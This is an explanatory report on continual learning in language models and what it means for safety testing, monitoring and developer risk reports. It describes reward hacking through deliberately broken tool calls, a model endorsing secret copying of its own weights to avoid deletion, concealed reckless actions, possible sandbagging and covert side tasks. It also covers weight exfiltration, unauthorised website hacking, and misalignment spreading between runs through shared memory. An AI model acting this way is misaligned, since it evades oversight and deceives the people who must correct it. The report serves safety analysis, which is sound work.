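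The method depends on how well the model learns from its context. On science questions, it scored below imitation with a three-billion-parameter model, but four points above it at seven billion parameters and seven points above it at 14 billion. This trend is promising for frontier models, although they are far larger than any model tested. Training took about four times as long as imitation, and the models still forgot some of what they had learned before. *iSDFT* (2026) notes that the original method treats the teacher's answer as the complete target, which favours new learning over retention. The newer method limits the teacher's influence on the student.

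### Twenty facts in a row

In July 2026, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues reported a harder test in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They taught a four-billion-parameter model twenty invented facts, merging each update into the weights before starting the next. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The questions tested whether the model could use the facts as well as recall them. One was whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

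| Training method for each fact | Accuracy on the first 19 facts after the twentieth |
|---|---|
| Imitation of one repeated statement | 1% |
| Distillation on answers the teacher wrote | 13% |
| Distillation on answers the student wrote | 27% to 31% |
| Imitation of 24 varied examples | 46% |

Learning from the student's own answers again beat learning from the teacher's. But imitation with varied examples did best, which seems to contradict the earlier study. The model's small size may partly explain this, since self-distillation had already proved weak at three billion parameters. The comparison also favoured imitation because Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model, wrote the varied examples, while the distillation methods relied on the small model's own explanations of the facts.

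How long a fact lasted depended mainly on how later facts were taught. After ten more facts, the model's accuracy on the original fact was 44% to 48% if the later training used varied examples and 8% to 9% if it used repeated statements. How the original fact was taught made no clear difference. An agent could therefore lose something it had learned properly if later updates were badly prepared.

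O'Neill and colleagues examined facts from the repeated-statement runs where the model now failed every question about the fact. In the median case, the model's log-probability for the original statement had kept 69% of its increase from training. Some forgetting may therefore be a loss of access to knowledge that the weights still contain.

For simple facts like these, putting a note in the prompt works better than updating the weights. The untrained model answered 91% of questions correctly when the fact was in its prompt, although the marking was more lenient. The case for weight updates is stronger for skills that are hard to write down.

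### Updating a few memory slots

Another approach limits how much of the network an update can change. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a pool of a million memory slots. The model reads only a few slots for each token, so different facts can occupy different slots.

Some slots serve general purposes, such as grammar, and changing them would do widespread damage. The method therefore scores each slot $i$ by how specific it is to the new material:

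$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\log\frac{N+1}{N_i+1}.$$

Here $c(i)$ counts how often the new material uses the slot, $N$ is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, and $N_i$ is how many of them use the slot. Suppose one slot accounts for 5% of uses in the new material but appears in 900 of 1,000 ordinary batches, while another accounts for 2% but appears in only four. The second slot scores about 20 times higher, so it is the better place to store the new fact. In the main test, the method updated the 500 highest-scoring slots and left everything else unchanged.

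When a model learned 1,000 trivia facts through sparse memory finetuning, its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% when training changed all the weights. However, the model needed memory layers from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) removes that requirement by adding the layers to models that have already been trained, and reports little forgetting. Both studies mainly tested facts. Changing a few memory slots may be enough to store a date, but probably not the judgment that a person develops over months in a job.

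### Parts that learn at different speeds

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, propose changing the structure of the whole network. In an ordinary language model, the attention mechanism adapts to every new token, while the weights stay fixed after training. Their design, from Google, adds blocks that update at intermediate speeds. If $g_t$ is the correction suggested by token $t$, block $\ell$ stores up its corrections and applies them every $C_\ell$ tokens:

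$$\theta^{(\ell)} \leftarrow \theta^{(\ell)} - \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{last } C_\ell \text{ tokens}} \eta_t\, g_t.$$

The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the size of each correction. Over a million tokens, a block with $C_\ell = 1{,}000$ would update 1,000 times and one with $C_\ell = 100{,}000$ would update ten times. The fast block can adapt to the current task. If it overwrites useful knowledge, a slower block may still hold that knowledge, which can then pass back to the fast block.

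*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports an experiment in which a model studied two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary learning from context, the model lost the first language when it studied the second, while a version that learned at three speeds nearly recovered its original score. The largest model the team trained from scratch with the new architecture, Hope, had 1.3 billion parameters. They also adapted an existing eight-billion-parameter model.

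The computer scientist Bing Liu told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". It still needs people to supply neatly packaged data. Behrouz himself doubted that the work was enough to solve continual learning. One version of the design also resets its faster blocks at the end of each context, so updates made during use may not last.

### What companies deploy in late 2026

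The largest public example of training on ordinary use comes from Cursor, which makes a coding assistant. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with its Composer model, converts the users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the results are good.

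In a comparison on live users, Cursor found that Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest, but frequent small improvements could add up. The process also rewarded some bad behavior. For instance, Cursor had been discarding examples with broken tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making a broken call when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

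At this pace, an agent working on a three-month project could pass through more than 400 versions of its model. But the developer, Cursor, still does the retraining. It chooses the rewards, trains one model on pooled experience and decides whether to release it. Jackson and colleagues say the feedback is so noisy that progress requires large batches. If a single agent took in 25,000 new tokens an hour, it would need about 240 working months to collect one billion. Cursor's success therefore doesn't show that an agent could learn the same way from its own job.

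| Type of update | Who controls it | Whose experience it uses | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | The developer | Data the developer selects | Standard practice |
| Custom fine-tuning | A business customer | The customer's examples | On sale, for example for Google's Gemini models |
| Frequent retraining on use | The developer | All users' interactions | In use at Cursor |
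| Learning in use | The system itself | Its own work | Research prototypes |

New versions now arrive quickly. By November, Epoch AI could test the successors to October's two best models. But no leading company has announced a general-purpose model that changes its own weights while working for a user. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* reports that, in March, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik described models that stop learning once released and depend on teams of experts to retrain them.

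One obstacle is the expense of giving each user separate weights, though small LoRA corrections would reduce it. *CLaaS* (2026), a research system, takes a step in this direction by training on feedback from a model's deployment and replaying earlier experiences. Another obstacle is trust. In *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, published by IBM, the company's Gabe Goodhart says customers expect a model that worked yesterday to work today. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is that it loses its certification, since every earlier safety review and test refers to the old weights. It proposes updates that leave the released file unchanged.

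### Sholto Douglas's forecast

Douglas forecast that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than four weeks of the year left, that looks wrong if it means a released frontier model that keeps learning by updating its weights. Public methods have made forgetting much less severe, but in the twenty-fact test, even the model trained with the best method answered fewer than half of the questions about earlier facts correctly by the end. Most of the evidence comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and people still prepared the training material.

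The forecast is more accurate if stored notes count. *When Memories Get Good* predicted that improvements in memory and long contexts would make this kind of learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027, and agents now carry preferences and project details from one session to the next. Whether that is "satisfying" depends on the standard. The best system in *Continual Learning Bench*, which used a model from the first half of the year, captured about a quarter of the possible gain, which is useful but well short of the steady improvement an employee makes over months.

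Anthropic or another company may also have a stronger unpublished method. To demonstrate one convincingly, researchers would have to follow one system through several months of varied work, with no engineer selecting its training data, and compare it with an identical system that had good notes but frozen weights. They would also have to retest the abilities the system had at the start.

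## What safety tests can show about a system that keeps changing

An agent that learned on the job for months would need new safety tests as well as new tests of ability. A frozen model's test results stay valid because the model people use is the one the developers tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that this stops being true once a system learns from its users, even if nobody attacks it.

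### The argument and its premises

The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. In tests before release, it refuses to write malware. Over the next six months, some users object to its refusals, saying they are security professionals, which is usually true. CodeBot learns that people who object tend to be legitimate, so it refuses less often. It also learns how to exploit software flaws from researchers who discuss them for good reasons. By then, the original tests no longer accurately describe its refusals or its abilities.

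In the conference lecture *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2025) argued that current safety tests assume a static model, take place before release and cost too much to repeat continually. Repeating them also creates a new problem, because a model that learns from everything it does may learn to pass the tests.

The argument rests on four premises, and some of them already hold for agents that only keep notes:

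| Premise | Agent with memory and frozen weights | Agent whose weights change in use |
|---|---|---|
| The system changes after the test | True now | True of research prototypes |
| The change can make it less safe | True in experiments | True in experiments |
| Developers cannot test every changed version | True if each user's agent has its own memory | True if each copy learns separately |
| Developers cannot remove just the harmful lesson | Often false, since people can delete a note | True with current methods |

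The essay sets memory aside as a different and easier case, because nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. But even if memory is easier to repair, experiments on frozen models show that old test results may not stay valid for an agent with memory.

### Agents that became less safe through ordinary work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents before and after they learned from tasks that were not meant to teach them anything harmful. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs and wrote down the strategies that worked. When it had access to those notes, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining 25%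 of requests with the notes.

The decline can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent behaved steadily until about round 60 and then became much less safe, so a test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. The logs showed that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

Models that invented coding problems and trained on their own solutions declined in safety more gradually but steadily as training continued, although the material contained nothing openly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

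Shao and colleagues also had agents write a tool for a harmless task and then gave them a similar but riskier task, such as unpacking an archive that might overwrite system files. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. Flawed tools accounted for 34.5 percentage points of this and careless use of sound tools for the other 31. The study had no comparison group that wrote a new tool for each task, so it shows that agents build and use tools carelessly, but not that experience made them worse.

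One possible explanation for the memory results is that a longer prompt distracts the model from its safety training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents collected experience from harmless web tasks and then received harmful requests. In a control condition, the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

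| Model | No experience | With experience | Extra text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

The content of the experience therefore caused most of the change. Records of successful work show how to finish a task but rarely when to decline one, so they push the agent towards acting. Safety got worse as the agent retrieved more records, and none of the seven models in the study returned to its original level of safety. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) found the same trade-off when agents refined their saved skills. After 100 steps, performance on harmless tasks rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points, but the agents also carried out more harmful requests.

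### Measuring the effect of memory alone

An agent may commit more violations over time because its work has become harder. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) found an example in the emails of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. As the collapse approached, the emails became more numerous and more sensitive, and even an agent with no memory committed more violations.

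To isolate the effect of memory, Al-Tawaha and colleagues saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions. They gave the agent the same 40 requests with each copy, without letting it record them, and gave the same requests to the model with no memory. They counted an unsafe answer as a violation only if the model without memory answered safely and the unsafe content matched something in the stored notes. For example, an assistant at a medical practice might use one diabetic patient's records when replying to another.

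Agents generally committed more violations as their memory grew. In two simulated offices, agents that searched their whole history reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while those that remembered only recent events mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. These rates would be much lower in ordinary use, because the researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot. Randomly chosen requests produced the same upward trend at lower rates.

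The study also tested coding agents on 20 routine jobs that involved passwords or other credentials. The researchers filled the agents' memories with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated notes. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents exposed credentials more often as the notes grew. With the fullest memory, GPT-5.4 exposed them in two of the 20 jobs on one platform and six on the other. The exact rates are uncertain with so few jobs, but the difference suggests that a result from one platform may not hold on another.

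*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that revised their own instructions, memory procedures or tools with identical agents that did not. The revising agents usually completed more tasks but had safety failures that the unchanged agents avoided. The researchers searched specifically for tasks with this pattern, so the benchmark shows that such failures occur but not how common they are.

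### One new fact

Even learning a fact can change how a model behaves. In *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, Juggins (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 invented documents describing a 2027 finding by a prestigious research group that the most advanced language models are moral persons. Juggins then asked the original and trained models 50 questions about an AI that had taken bitcoin from its user as payment for degrading work. The original model almost never sympathised with the AI, but the trained one did in 38% of its answers. Putting a summary of the finding in the prompt had an even larger effect, so an agent with frozen weights might change in the same way after reading a report.

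In longer simulated conversations, the trained model behaved very differently from the original only when the subject was AI welfare. In one of these conversations, it endorsed secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion. In five workplace scenarios, including two in which it faced shutdown, it behaved much like the original. The result is preliminary because each scenario was run at most five times, but it suggests that a standard set of tests could miss such a change unless it happened to raise the relevant topic.

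Most of these experiments measured what agents were willing to do, but a developer's inability argument depends on what a system can do. There is much less evidence that experience adds dangerous abilities. CodeBot's growing knowledge of software flaws is plausible, but the example comes from a thought experiment.

### Testing the path as well as the current version

Ideally, developers would test a learning system after every update. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user. They propose trajectory-centred evaluation, which studies how a system's behaviour changes with experience. (Here "trajectory" means the path of the system's behaviour over many sessions, rather than the record of one run.)

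Before release, evaluators would put many copies of the system through long simulated histories. Some histories would follow scripts, including scripts written by would-be attackers. Others would use simulated users who react to the system, or let the system choose its own tasks. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause learning, measure what each copy can do and tends to do, and then resume learning. The results would show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how likely each one is.

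After release, a monitor trained on these histories would forecast how a particular copy is likely to change, given its current state and upcoming work, whereas retesting a snapshot can show only what the copy does now.

The forecasts could fail if small differences in experience lead to very different behaviour, as small differences in the atmosphere can lead to very different weather. The refund that changed the service agent's behaviour suggests that this can happen. The forecasts could also fail if a system has several stable patterns of behaviour and only some of them appear in the simulations. Testers could not rule out sensitivity to small differences however many copies behaved well, though a single pair of diverging copies would prove it.

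Simulating months of work realistically is also hard. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports a method that works for fixed models. Researchers take anonymised conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and estimate from those replies how often it will misbehave after release. To test an agent with three months of memory this way, they would need a three-month history in which the agent's own actions had consequences. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an online essay, argues that testers could create a memory of the right size but would struggle to reproduce those chains of cause and effect.

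Trajectory-centred evaluation is still mostly a proposal. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to try it on existing agents with memory, and they want developers to favour learning methods whose effects are easier to predict.

### An example over three months

Consider a hypothetical assistant that answers messages for a medical practice. Its weights are frozen, and it keeps notes on every patient. Testers put the same 400 requests to it at release, after one month and after three, and switch off note-taking during each test. They also test a copy with an empty memory. Suppose these are the shares of answers that reveal private information:

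| | At release | After one month | After three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant with its notes | 2% | 5% | 11% |
| Copy with an empty memory | 2% | 2% | 2% |

By the third month, the release result applies only to the copy without notes. The requests and the weights have stayed the same, so the extra nine points come from the notes. If the weights had changed too, the testers would also need to test the new weights with an empty memory and the old weights with the current notes.

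A developer that tested only these snapshots would discover the 11% rate after the assistant had already revealed patients' details. With trajectory-centred evaluation, it might have run 100 copies of the assistant through three simulated months at different practices before release. Suppose 80 copies stayed below 4% and the other 20, all at practices with many similar patients, went above 10%. After one month, the developer could see that this practice resembled those 20 practices and restrict each memory search to the patient concerned.

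### Retesting and rolling back

Developers can retest every update and undo the bad ones, which works well when one company trains one shared model. Cursor already checks every retrained version of its coding model and could add any safety tests that fit into its five-hour cycle.

Retesting after each update works less well when every copy learns separately. Chan considers a case in which each Fortune 500 company has a model that updates every minute. That would produce 720,000 new versions a day, and at $100 per test, testing them all would cost $72 million a day. Testing a random sample would be far cheaper, but a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one copy in 10,000 would still require about 30,000 tests. The developer would then have to find the other affected copies.

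Monitoring a model during use may cost less. In an updated version of the lecture, Chan (2026) points to small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and perform about as well as language-model monitors at a fraction of the cost. But Chan knew of no one who had applied them to continually learning models, and did not expect them to be enough.

Privacy makes retesting even harder. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends testing an updated agent with the memory, tool policies and workflows it will actually use. The medical assistant's memory consists of patients' records, which the practice may be unable to share. An automatic test could run on the practice's own computers and report only the number of failures, but the developer could not read the failed answers to find out what went wrong.

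Slow change can escape even frequent tests. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system whose compliance with safety rules falls by 1% with each update. After 50 updates, the remaining share is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61,$$

a loss of about 40%, although no single update would set off an alarm. Comparing each version with the one tested at release, rather than with its immediate predecessor, largely solves this problem. The remaining limit is the precision of the test. In the medical example, a rise from 2% to 3% means 12 bad answers instead of 8, which could easily be chance.

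Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows how to measure that limit. Kaplan compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model to measure how much they vary by chance, and can then reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. In an early version of the experiment, a single overall score hid changes concentrated in particular traits, such as the model's tendency to seek extra resources for itself.

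Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and found that reasoning hid even more of the change in behaviour. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked normal even after training on material that was three-quarters harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour had clearly shifted, and the shift grew with the share of harmful advice. An operator who turned off reasoning to save money could therefore expose a change that the safety test had missed.

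As a less resource-intensive check, *RADE* (2026) proposes counting how often two versions give different types of response to the same request, such as when one answers and the other refuses. This would reveal a fall in refusals but not the medical assistant's problem, because a safe reply and one that leaks a patient's details both count as answers.

Reusing a safety test can also make it less reliable. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suspended learning during testing, which stops the agent from learning the test directly. But a developer who keeps only the updates that pass may still gradually select for changes that improve results on that test without making the agent safer. The survey on self-improvement therefore recommends judging each new version with tests that weren't used to select it.

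Once a test reveals a problem, the developer has to decide what to undo. Restoring an older memory or set of weights also discards anything useful the agent has learned since. Deleting one bad lesson is better if someone can find it, as with the generous refund. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, however, each record was harmless by itself, so there was no obvious one to delete. Rollback also cannot unsend an email or take back a lesson the agent has already passed to other copies.

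Milder repairs have only partly worked. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, far below the original 99.4%. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks retrieved notes before the agent replies. It caught 97% to 98% of violations in the two simulated offices, but judging by the published scores, about half of its alarms were false.

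### Correcting a system that learns

The ability to learn also gives developers a faster way to fix mistakes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that developers could retrain an agent soon after it handles a new situation badly, instead of waiting for the next model. *SafeEvolve* (2026) describes such a system, which collects experience about safety, adds it to the agent's scaffold and later trains the model on it.

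Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that such corrections need testing too. When they added records of refused harmful requests to an agent's memory, the rise in harmful behaviour mostly stopped. But the agent completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had learned to refuse too much.

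## Anthropic's risk reports and the argument from limited autonomy

Anthropic publishes risk reports explaining why it thinks its models are safe enough to use. In the first, a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) rated the risk from misaligned autonomous actions as very low but not completely negligible. In February 2026, it still based its argument partly on its best model being unable to carry out long and complex plans. By August, it had raised the rating to low.

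### The argument of February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that February, deals with Claude Opus 4.6, which the company's staff used heavily for writing code and generating data. One of the dangers it covers is sabotage, in which a model misuses its access to an organisation's systems in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. A model might, for example, falsify the results of safety research. Anthropic's argument that this risk was very low can be reduced to six premises:

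1. Anthropic's training is unlikely to give a model a dangerous goal that it pursues consistently across situations.
2. Tests and monitoring of early use found no such goal in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 could not have hidden such a goal from the testers.
4. Opus 4.6 has trouble carrying out complex long-term plans, and it can do little planning without writing its reasoning down.
5. A complex plan or harmful goal that arose in one run could not easily reach many other runs unnoticed.
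6. Causing a catastrophe despite the safeguards would take more long-term planning and coordination than Opus 4.6 could manage.

Premises 1 to 3 support the conclusion that the model had no dangerous, consistent goal. Anthropic was less sure that the model never behaved dangerously in rare situations, since no set of tests can cover them all. Premises 4 to 6 support the conclusion that staff would probably stop the model in time if it did turn harmful in one of those situations.

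The evidence for premise 4 came largely from a survey of 16 staff members, none of whom thought that better scaffolding could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They said that it could not manage week-long tasks with the usual ambiguity and had difficulty revising its plans when new information arrived. But Anthropic called its case for ruling out this level of autonomy more tenuous than for any previous model. On one task, a new scaffold helped Opus 4.6 make a program run 427 times faster, more than double its result with the standard setup. Anthropic had set the threshold at 300 times, which was meant to represent 40 hours of expert work. Part of the limit therefore came from the scaffold, which is easier to improve than the model.

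Longer horizons weaken premise 4 directly, because a model that can manage a week-long project can probably manage a week-long harmful one. They also make premise 3 harder to support. Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4.6 could not hide a goal included the model's careless mistakes, such as getting dates wrong and deleting files by accident. A model reliable enough to work for months would make fewer of the mistakes that might expose it.

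Lasting memory weakens premise 5. Anthropic reasoned that a model that turned harmful would be very unlikely to have the means to cause a catastrophe within a single context window. It would have to pass its plan to later windows or other runs through code, messages or other text that people and automatic monitors can read. Most routes to catastrophe would also take at least a few days to become irreversible, which gives staff time to respond. Suppose a plan reaches 300 runs, and each has an independent 1% chance of alerting someone. The chance that all 300 go unnoticed is

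$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

A shared memory would make the plan easier to pass on, because later runs read the memory as a normal part of their work. The runs would also be less independent, since a reviewer who once judged a note harmless might ignore it in later runs. If the agents learned through weight updates instead, reviewers might have no readable note to find.

Anthropic also counted context compaction as an obstacle to passing on a plan. But compaction summaries tend to keep the task, so a harmful plan that the agent treated as its task might survive.

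### The Mythos Preview report

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, covers Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic found no dangerous coherent goals in the model and considered it the best-aligned it had released. The company rated the risk as very low, but still higher than for previous models. Staff gave Mythos Preview more access and supervised it less often. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but gets hired for more dangerous climbs.

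The model also sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. Anthropic found that it was dishonest about such actions, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than two completions per million. Anthropic saw no sign of a hidden goal behind this behaviour and attributed it to the model's pursuit of its assigned tasks.

By April, Anthropic had given up most of premise 4. It thought Mythos Preview might be able to do everything the risk scenarios required if the model had enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. The company therefore relied on the narrower claim that the model could not reliably do these things in secret and without practice. This argument depends on the monitoring as well as on the model's abilities.

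The evidence for the narrower limit was mixed. In one test, the model had to complete a hidden side task while appearing to work only on its main task. In attempts with long written reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded undetected 3.8% of the time, compared with about zero for earlier models. When told to act only if confident of success, it attempted just one of the tasks and succeeded undetected about 35% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that none of its tests directly measured the dangerous tasks, such as secretly copying a model's weights. It also could not rule out that the model had underperformed on purpose.

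The change is visible in how Anthropic rated its protections against a model that copies its weights to an outside server and operates there:

| Protection | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to try | Moderate | Moderate |
| Staff and monitors would notice | Moderate | Weak |
| An escaped model could do limited harm | Moderate | Moderate |
| Security around the weights | Weak | Weak |
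| The model would struggle to fund and maintain itself | Weak | Not listed |

Anthropic still described sustained independent operation as probably near or beyond Mythos Preview's limits, so the last row doesn't mean that it thought the model could support itself. For a scenario in which a copy runs unmonitored on Anthropic's own computers, it relied partly on the model's likely inability to act coherently and covertly for several months, a protection that longer horizons would remove.

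The April report also describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to put flaws into code, but only after it had worked through several contexts with the same memory file. Anthropic's alignment audit did not detect this model, although its audits had caught most of the misaligned models in earlier exercises. The company's monitoring did catch the harmful behaviour when it occurred. Anthropic pointed out that its staff's current use of models would not have triggered the behaviour, but a new tool or scaffold could change that. Because the behaviour was trained deliberately, the experiment is little evidence of how often it would arise by accident. It does show that an audit of a model with an empty memory can miss harmful behaviour that appears later.

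### Why the rating rose in August

The rating had not risen when Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. The executive summary of the model's system card first described the alignment risk as low, but Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the rest of the document.

The August report raised the risk rating from very low to low. It covers events up to 15 July and includes an internal system called Model 2, which Anthropic describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and does not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the higher rating to recent cybersecurity incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz's claim-by-claim review, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), gives a slightly different reason, which is that Anthropic thought its arguments still supported a rating of very low but had become less certain of them.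 The two explanations are compatible, since the incidents gave the company grounds for doubt.

Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each part $k$, it considers the probability $p_k$ that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm $h_k$ if it does, and the fraction $u_k$ of that harm that the safeguards fail to prevent. The total is

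$$R = \sum_k p_k\,h_k\,u_k.$$

The company cannot measure most of these quantities, so it gives qualitative arguments that they are low. Many of these arguments depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. If that claim is false, finding no misalignment is much weaker evidence that there is none, and the safeguards are less likely to work.

An invented example shows why doubt about a single claim can raise the whole rating. Suppose the claim is true, unknown misalignment has a 1% probability, and 30% of the harm would get past the safeguards. The product is 0.3%. If the models are in fact good at acting covertly, the figures might be 10% and 90%, for a product of 9%. A one-in-ten chance that the claim is false brings the average to

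$$0.9 \times 0.3\% + 0.1 \times 9\% = 1.17\%,$$

or about four times the original figure. Anthropic could therefore believe that each of its claims was probably true and still have good reason to raise the rating.

Mowshowitz agrees with the "low" rating but doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. The criticism is fair, and Anthropic had already acknowledged in its April report that its main system for monitoring internal use did not cover most evaluations.

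### Misalignment that spreads during use

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model could pass every test and have good motives at release, yet still become dangerous in use. An unusually ambitious real-world task might lead one run to adopt a harmful long-term goal, which it could then pass to other runs. Testers could not easily have found this problem before release because the situation had never come up.

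A goal could spread unintentionally if other runs imitate behaviour they find in shared code or on the internet. As an example, Redwood Research cites a period when Grok, xAI's chatbot, often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. A run could also spread its goal deliberately by gaining unauthorised access and changing other runs' memory files or instructions. An agent with an ambitious long-term goal has a reason to do this, because more copies could then work towards that goal, while an agent that wants only to finish its current task usually has no such reason.

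A simple model from the study of epidemics shows how memory could matter. Let $r$ be the average number of further runs to which each affected run passes the goal. If $r$ is below 1, a chain that starts with one run eventually includes an average of

$$\frac{1}{1-r}$$

runs. If 20 later runs read an affected run's notes, and each has a 3% chance of adopting the goal, then $r = 0.6$ and the average chain includes 2.5 runs. If the notes last twice as long and 40 runs read them, $r$ rises to 1.2. The chain can then keep growing until someone stops it.

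Redwood Research considers this the most plausible way for consistently hostile AI behaviour to arise in the near future. In the scenario that safety researchers discuss more often, a model has a harmful goal before release and must hide it throughout training and testing. A model whose harmful goal first appears in use does not need to be able to do this. Redwood Research thought the danger was quite unlikely with the models of the time, because they were not reliable enough, stealthy enough or good enough at long-term planning. It expects the danger to grow as developers give agents shared context, lasting memory and continual learning.

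Among the company documents Redwood Research reviewed, only Anthropic's Mythos Preview report discussed this kind of spread. The reports from OpenAI (GPT-5.5), Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1), xAI (Grok 4.1) and Meta (Muse Spark) did not, although Meta did assess the overall risk of losing control. Redwood Research largely agreed with Anthropic's analysis but noted that the company's overall assessment of alignment risk never referred to it. Redwood Research proposed that Anthropic treat spread between runs as a separate risk pathway and assess whether a model's motives remain stable throughout its use.

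Redwood Research also argued that a developer could not infer much about a more capable model from the fact that its earlier models had never spread misalignment. The developer also could not count on clumsy early attempts to reveal the problem before a successful one, because agents might make serious attempts only when they had a good opportunity.

Anthropic's August report lists eight risk pathways but does not include spread between runs. Anthropic partly addresses this by arguing that a model is very unlikely to become broadly misaligned in use if it showed no sign of this in training. That argument is more persuasive for a model that starts each session afresh than for one with lasting memory, given that Anthropic's own audit missed the model with the memory file. The Hugging Face incident also shows that a plan can pass between many supposedly isolated runs, but it is weaker evidence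 about the spread of goals, because the agents were trying to succeed at a test they had been given.

### Whether long tasks produce long-range goals

Spread is most dangerous if some runs acquire long-range goals, and training is one possible source of such goals. In February, part of Anthropic's case for premise 1 was that it did not train models on extremely long tasks or on tasks with real-world effects. Such tasks might reward a model for seeking power, since money, access and influence are useful for almost any large project. As a check, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each training environment for this danger from 0 to 100. None of the environments it managed to rate scored above 18. This is modest evidence, because the ratings came from another of Anthropic's models and had no clear standard.

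In April, Anthropic again said that its training was unlikely to encourage power-seeking. But it noted that rewarding a model for long-range planning could in theory have this effect even if every rewarded outcome was harmless. The model might learn that acquiring resources generally helps, and then acquire them where nobody wants it to. This would make premise 1 harder to defend for a company that trains models to work for months.

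The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that training favours short-term reward because it takes place over at most a week. If a task has $T$ steps and the reward at step $t$ is $r_t$, reinforcement learning takes account only of the total

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

The training reward excludes anything that happens after step $T$. Suppose a model gives up one point during a week-long task in order to gain ten points a month later. The reward reflects only the lost point, so training makes the behaviour less likely. On this argument, training should gradually remove a model's tendency to sacrifice reward now for a distant goal.

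But the argument doesn't rule out long-term goals, because training acts on a model's behaviour, and several goals can produce the same behaviour for a week. A model aimed at a high score and one aimed at keeping its software project successful for years might both write good code today, and training would do little to favour one over the other. The argument also becomes weaker as tasks get longer, because a three-month task would reward plans that take three months to produce results.

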